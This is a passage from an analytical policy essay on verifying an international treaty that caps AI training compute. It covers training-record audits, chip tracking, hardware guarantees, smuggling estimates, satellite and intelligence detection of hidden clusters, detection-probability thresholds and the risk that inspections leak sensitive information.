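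Inspectors can also check the training records. The developer saves copies of the model during training. The inspectors choose stretches of training at random and repeat them on chips they trust, to see whether they get the same result. If B had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one falsified stretch about 95 per cent of the time.

That works for false statements about declared training, but B might leave a run out of the records. To catch an omitted run, inspectors have to account for all the work the site could have done. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 8 per cent of that capacity, and less than 0.8 per cent at a site ten times as large. The accounts of the largest sites would therefore have to balance to within 1 per cent, which is about the precision the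 IAEA expects at plants that extract plutonium. Inspectors can do better if they can tell what kind of work the chips are doing as well as how much.

Some monitoring could start soon. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the AI Futures Project's scenario by a writer who contributed to the scenario.

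Chips that monitor themselves are further off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes sealing a second processor in with each AI chip to report what the chip has done or block forbidden work. Existing commercial security parts would probably not withstand a determined government, and each state would worry that the other had built in a secret way around the controls. One remedy is to fit two such processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if they disagree.

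Processors that block forbidden work also create a risk that report-only processors do not. If B found a flaw that let it unlock all its chips at once, it could gain a lead while A's chips were still restricted. With report-only processors, A could at least respond in kind as soon as it noticed the violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring can keep known sites compliant, because inspectors can have the power cut off as a last resort. But this requires inspectors to be present, and B could expel them and start a forbidden run the same day. A would know at once, so the detection probability would be close to 1 if A could still respond in time. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, B would pass the MIRI limit within six hours. Whether A could still respond in time would depend on how much further B had to go to gain a real advantage.

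### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a known data centre. If the tracking broke down, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the best AI chips today.

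*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds random visits to check that registered chips are still where their owners say they are. Inspectors would also examine one in every thousand finished chips for tampering. If B had altered 100 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be about 10 per cent, rising to 63 per cent for 1,000 chips and 95 per cent for 3,000. The overall chance of detection should be higher because this would be the last of several checks.

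Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative journalism document nearly 300,000. Public evidence therefore covers about 45 per cent of the median estimate, and some of it appeared only after the chips had arrived.

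Chip smuggling has continued despite efforts to stop it. American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, and resellers in China now look for them. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia.

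An agreement could work better than export controls because China would have promised to help. But a government that planned to cheat would keep that promise only where inspectors could see. The smuggling figures are therefore a better guide than the written plan to the case that worries A, in which China cheats. The agreement would still track every chip, whereas export controls mostly try to intercept diverted ones.

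### Finding chips that someone has hidden

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not reveal the ones that buyers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

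Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI looked only for the largest data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and has located those that hold about 15 per cent of the chips. Its older collection of chip clusters, from early 2025, included only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but nobody outside them knows how much.

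Analysts search satellite images mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, but the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. An array of towers beside such a small building stands out, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and the cooling for 100 looks like ordinary air conditioning.

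In one test, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres from above found every site over 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10,000 H100s as roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, but they point out that this figure rests on a single analysis. No one was trying to hide the sites in the sample, either. If B conceals its work, Koopmanschap and Barten think A could not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

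Electricity records are of limited help. Unlike most businesses, data centres use a steady amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. B might also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for the largest cluster in the table.

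The people working on a secret project are harder to disguise. Any of its engineers, builders or suppliers may talk, and A's intelligence services can watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. But this evidence also gets weaker as sites shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people.

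A may have its best chance of detecting a data center while B is still building it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically possible, though keeping the chips running through a long training run would be extremely hard. A would have trouble finding the finished site, but few companies can make the pressure vessels, and A can track the ships that lay power cables.

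### Why the limit becomes easier to evade

A FLOP limit is a proxy for what governments care about, a model's capability. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. A cluster of 100 H100s could then train it in under four weeks rather than nearly eight months. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up with the algorithms, but A would then have to find smaller clusters.

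Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the work of a 10 MW data centre would need less than 1 MW after five years. Satellites can find a 10 MW site, but they probably could not find the smaller site doing the same amount of forbidden computing.

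A third change is that a training run no longer has to happen in one place. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind's work on a way to train a model across several distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. B could then divide one large cluster into small ones, but this would give A more chances to find the project. If finding any one site exposes the whole project, ten sites, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, give A a 65 per cent chance overall. Splitting a site that A would find 60 per cent of the time into ten helps B only if A has less than about a 9 per cent chance of finding each part.

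Models that reason at length can do more without a new training run if they use more computing on each answer. The MIRI draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors would have to monitor models after their main training too.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a hidden project is less worrying because better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power. The largest projects should therefore stay ahead of it and could use their lead to defend against it. This argument is good if the agreement aims to keep the two sides roughly level, but much weaker if it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a hidden project that succeeded late would be as dangerous as one that succeeded early.

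The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. This addresses the cause of the problem, but inspectors would have to find a few people working on an idea, and satellites and chip registers would not help much with that. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once an ordinary university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, any agreement would have to rely on trust.

### How likely A is to find a secret project

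Nobody has measured the probability that monitoring would catch a covert AI project, and they could hardly do so yet, because there is no agreement for such a project to violate. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method.

The closest published figures come from the AI Futures Project's work on Plan A, which estimates how many chips could be traced and how long a hidden project would take, rather than the probability of detection. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of that work, the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, most of them because they are in enormous data centres and the others through sales records. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive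 advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The monitoring equipment would at first cost less than ten billion dollars.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about their model.

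The figure of 98.5 per cent is a worldwide average, so it does not show that the United States could audit at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, as Astral Codex Ten concludes. Applied to today's 20.2 million chips, it would leave about 300,000 untraced, and most of those could be in China. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled computing power with no public trace amounts to about 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 18 per cent of China's total. Compulsory declarations and inspections should reduce this share, but they would have to reduce it a great deal for the United States to audit 98.5 per cent of China's chips.

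The estimate of more than a decade matters more for A's decision than the share of chips. A hidden cluster of 300,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about two hours, so A would have almost no chance of catching every violation while it was happening. But if B needs ten years to turn its violations into a decisive advantage, A has ten years to find the cluster. A modest rate of one finding every 31 months on average was enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause. At that rate, A would have a 98 per cent chance of finding the cluster within ten years. If B needs only two years, the chance is 54 per cent.

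Both figures depend on A looking in the right places. They also depend heavily on a forecast of B's progress, which nobody can check in advance. An agreement that let legal research move quickly could shorten the ten years without B acquiring any more chips, if B could copy the results.

### Combining several kinds of monitoring

No single method is good enough on its own against a hidden site of moderate size, so every serious proposal uses several. Suppose satellites have a 30 per cent chance of finding the site in time, chip records have a 30 per cent chance and informants have a 20 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

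0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39

so A has about a 61 per cent chance of finding it.

If whatever defeats the strongest method also defeats the weaker ones, the weaker ones add nothing, and A's chance is only 30 per cent. Real cases would usually fall in between. A convincing cover story might explain both the building and its electricity bill, but it would do less to stop an engineer from talking.

B will also choose the least-watched route. If A would catch 95 per cent of violations at known data centres, 85 per cent of attempts to divert new chips and 61 per cent of hidden clusters, and the three routes are equally useful to B, A's real detection probability is 61 per cent.

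The routes may not be equally useful, however. The threshold of 0.8 in the two-period game came from a cost of 9 and a gain of 45. If a small hidden cluster offers half the gain at the same cost, the threshold for that route falls to 0.6, and a 61 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter its use. A needs the detection probability for each route to be above that route's own threshold.

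The threat of war does not deter violations that would harm A less than a war would. Deterring these smaller violations would require a response less harmful to A, such as sanctions or cutting off the violator's access to legal chips.

### How this compares with the critical values

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also gives a condition for an agreement to last, and it is easy to convert into a detection probability. Set the value of the agreement to each state at 1, and the value of losing a race or of a catastrophe at 0. If U is the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and v the cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't, cheating is not worthwhile as long as

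U(1 − p)v < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, v must stay below 0.74. Suppose a cheater is certain to win if not detected in time, and wins half the time if detected. Then v, the cheater's chance of winning, is 1 − d/2, and d, the chance of timely detection, must be above 0.52. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, d must be above about 0.89. Like every threshold so far, this one depends on how much the states want to win, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that its result is very sensitive to that value.

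The next table sets the three hypothetical methods against this threshold and four from the earlier examples.

| Example | Detection needed | If the methods are independent (61%) | If they fail together (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's pause | 32% | enough | just too low |
| Simple rule, 50% chance that B cheats | 50% | enough | too low |
| Hardware guarantees, winning worth 1.5 | 52% | enough | too low |
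| Two-period game | 80% | too low | too low |
| Simple rule, 80% chance that B cheats | 87.5% | too low | too low |

A very large violation should be easier to detect. An undisguised 100 MW data centre would take a long time to build and be clearly visible from space, so A's chance of finding it should be higher than any figure in the table. The chance is lower if B hides the site, but nobody can say by how much.

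For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, satellites add almost nothing to the chance of detection. The other two methods would together have a 44 per cent chance of detecting it if they worked as well as before. If the smaller scale halved each method's chance, the combined chance would be about 24 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table. Whether that should worry A depends on what B could do with 1,000 chips. Today B could break the MIRI limit in 23 days, but it would still have far less computing power than the leading companies. As algorithms improve, a cluster of that size will become more useful to B without becoming easier for A to detect.

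A also has to find the violation in time to act on it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after B has trained and copied the model gives A information but no warning. Inspectors can destroy an illegal centrifuge once they find it, but they can never be sure they have found every copy of a file. Monitoring therefore matters most before training, when B is collecting chips and arranging power. A data centre that already has the chips is past those stages, so monitoring there has to be continuous.

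### What inspectors would learn

Better monitoring also lets each state learn more about the other, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this problem is manageable for AI because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Agreements on such technologies have been easier to verify in the past. Inspectors could then examine the project without examining anything else.

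Daley is much less confident. He places AI computing somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is easy to recognise, but it may do both commercial work and intelligence analysis on the same day. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips B has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. From the answers, A would also learn how quickly B could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are.

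Much of this disagreement comes from people having different agreements in mind. *The Manhattan Trap* is right about a separate government project on the scale of the original Manhattan Project, which a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to catch. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect much ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 MW. A site of that size could hold enough chips to break the limit within eight months. The stricter the limit, the less distinct the forbidden activity is from ordinary business. Scher and colleagues themselves list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft agreement.

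A list of every data centre would also serve as a list of targets for a state considering an attack on its rival's AI programme. The addresses of the largest sites would add little, because those sites are already visible. Details of their power supplies and cooling would add more, as would knowing which sites do military work. In the simple rule, disclosing this information raises W, the value of attacking, along with d.

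Daley's main argument is that these problems make one another worse. B fears spying and restricts what inspectors can see. A is then less sure that B is complying, and politicians in A who dislike the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, which makes B more afraid. Better software for analysing the data may not help, because although it lets A detect more violations, it also lets A infer more secrets from the same records. B also has to consider what A might learn from those records in ten years, with tools that do not exist yet.

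He gives an example from the talks on a nuclear test ban. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock, so a state might have been able to hide a test this way. Nobody knew how well the method would work in practice, but opponents of a ban assumed that it would work very well and concluded that no ban was verifiable. An opponent of an AI agreement could make the same argument about any hiding place that researchers have imagined.

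The history of arms control supports him on the direction of these effects but offers little evidence of their strength, and states have sometimes broken the cycle, as they did with the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm that inspectors learned only whether it was complying. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole monitoring system when the other side is a hostile government.

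Even a perfect filter would not make a state want the agreement. Daley assumes that both states value early warning of what the other is doing. A state that expects to win a lasting advantage has reason to refuse, since warning its rival would reduce that advantage.

He proposes that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists start testing monitoring systems before anyone negotiates a treaty, at first through separate national or unofficial exercises. An international group of seismologists and other experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI is changing too fast to wait that long. The tests would examine what each system can detect, what sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. If one team hid computing clusters of different sizes and another searched for them, they would produce the first measured rates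 of detection. Those rates would probably overstate the chance of catching a real rival, which would have more money than the testers and years to prepare.
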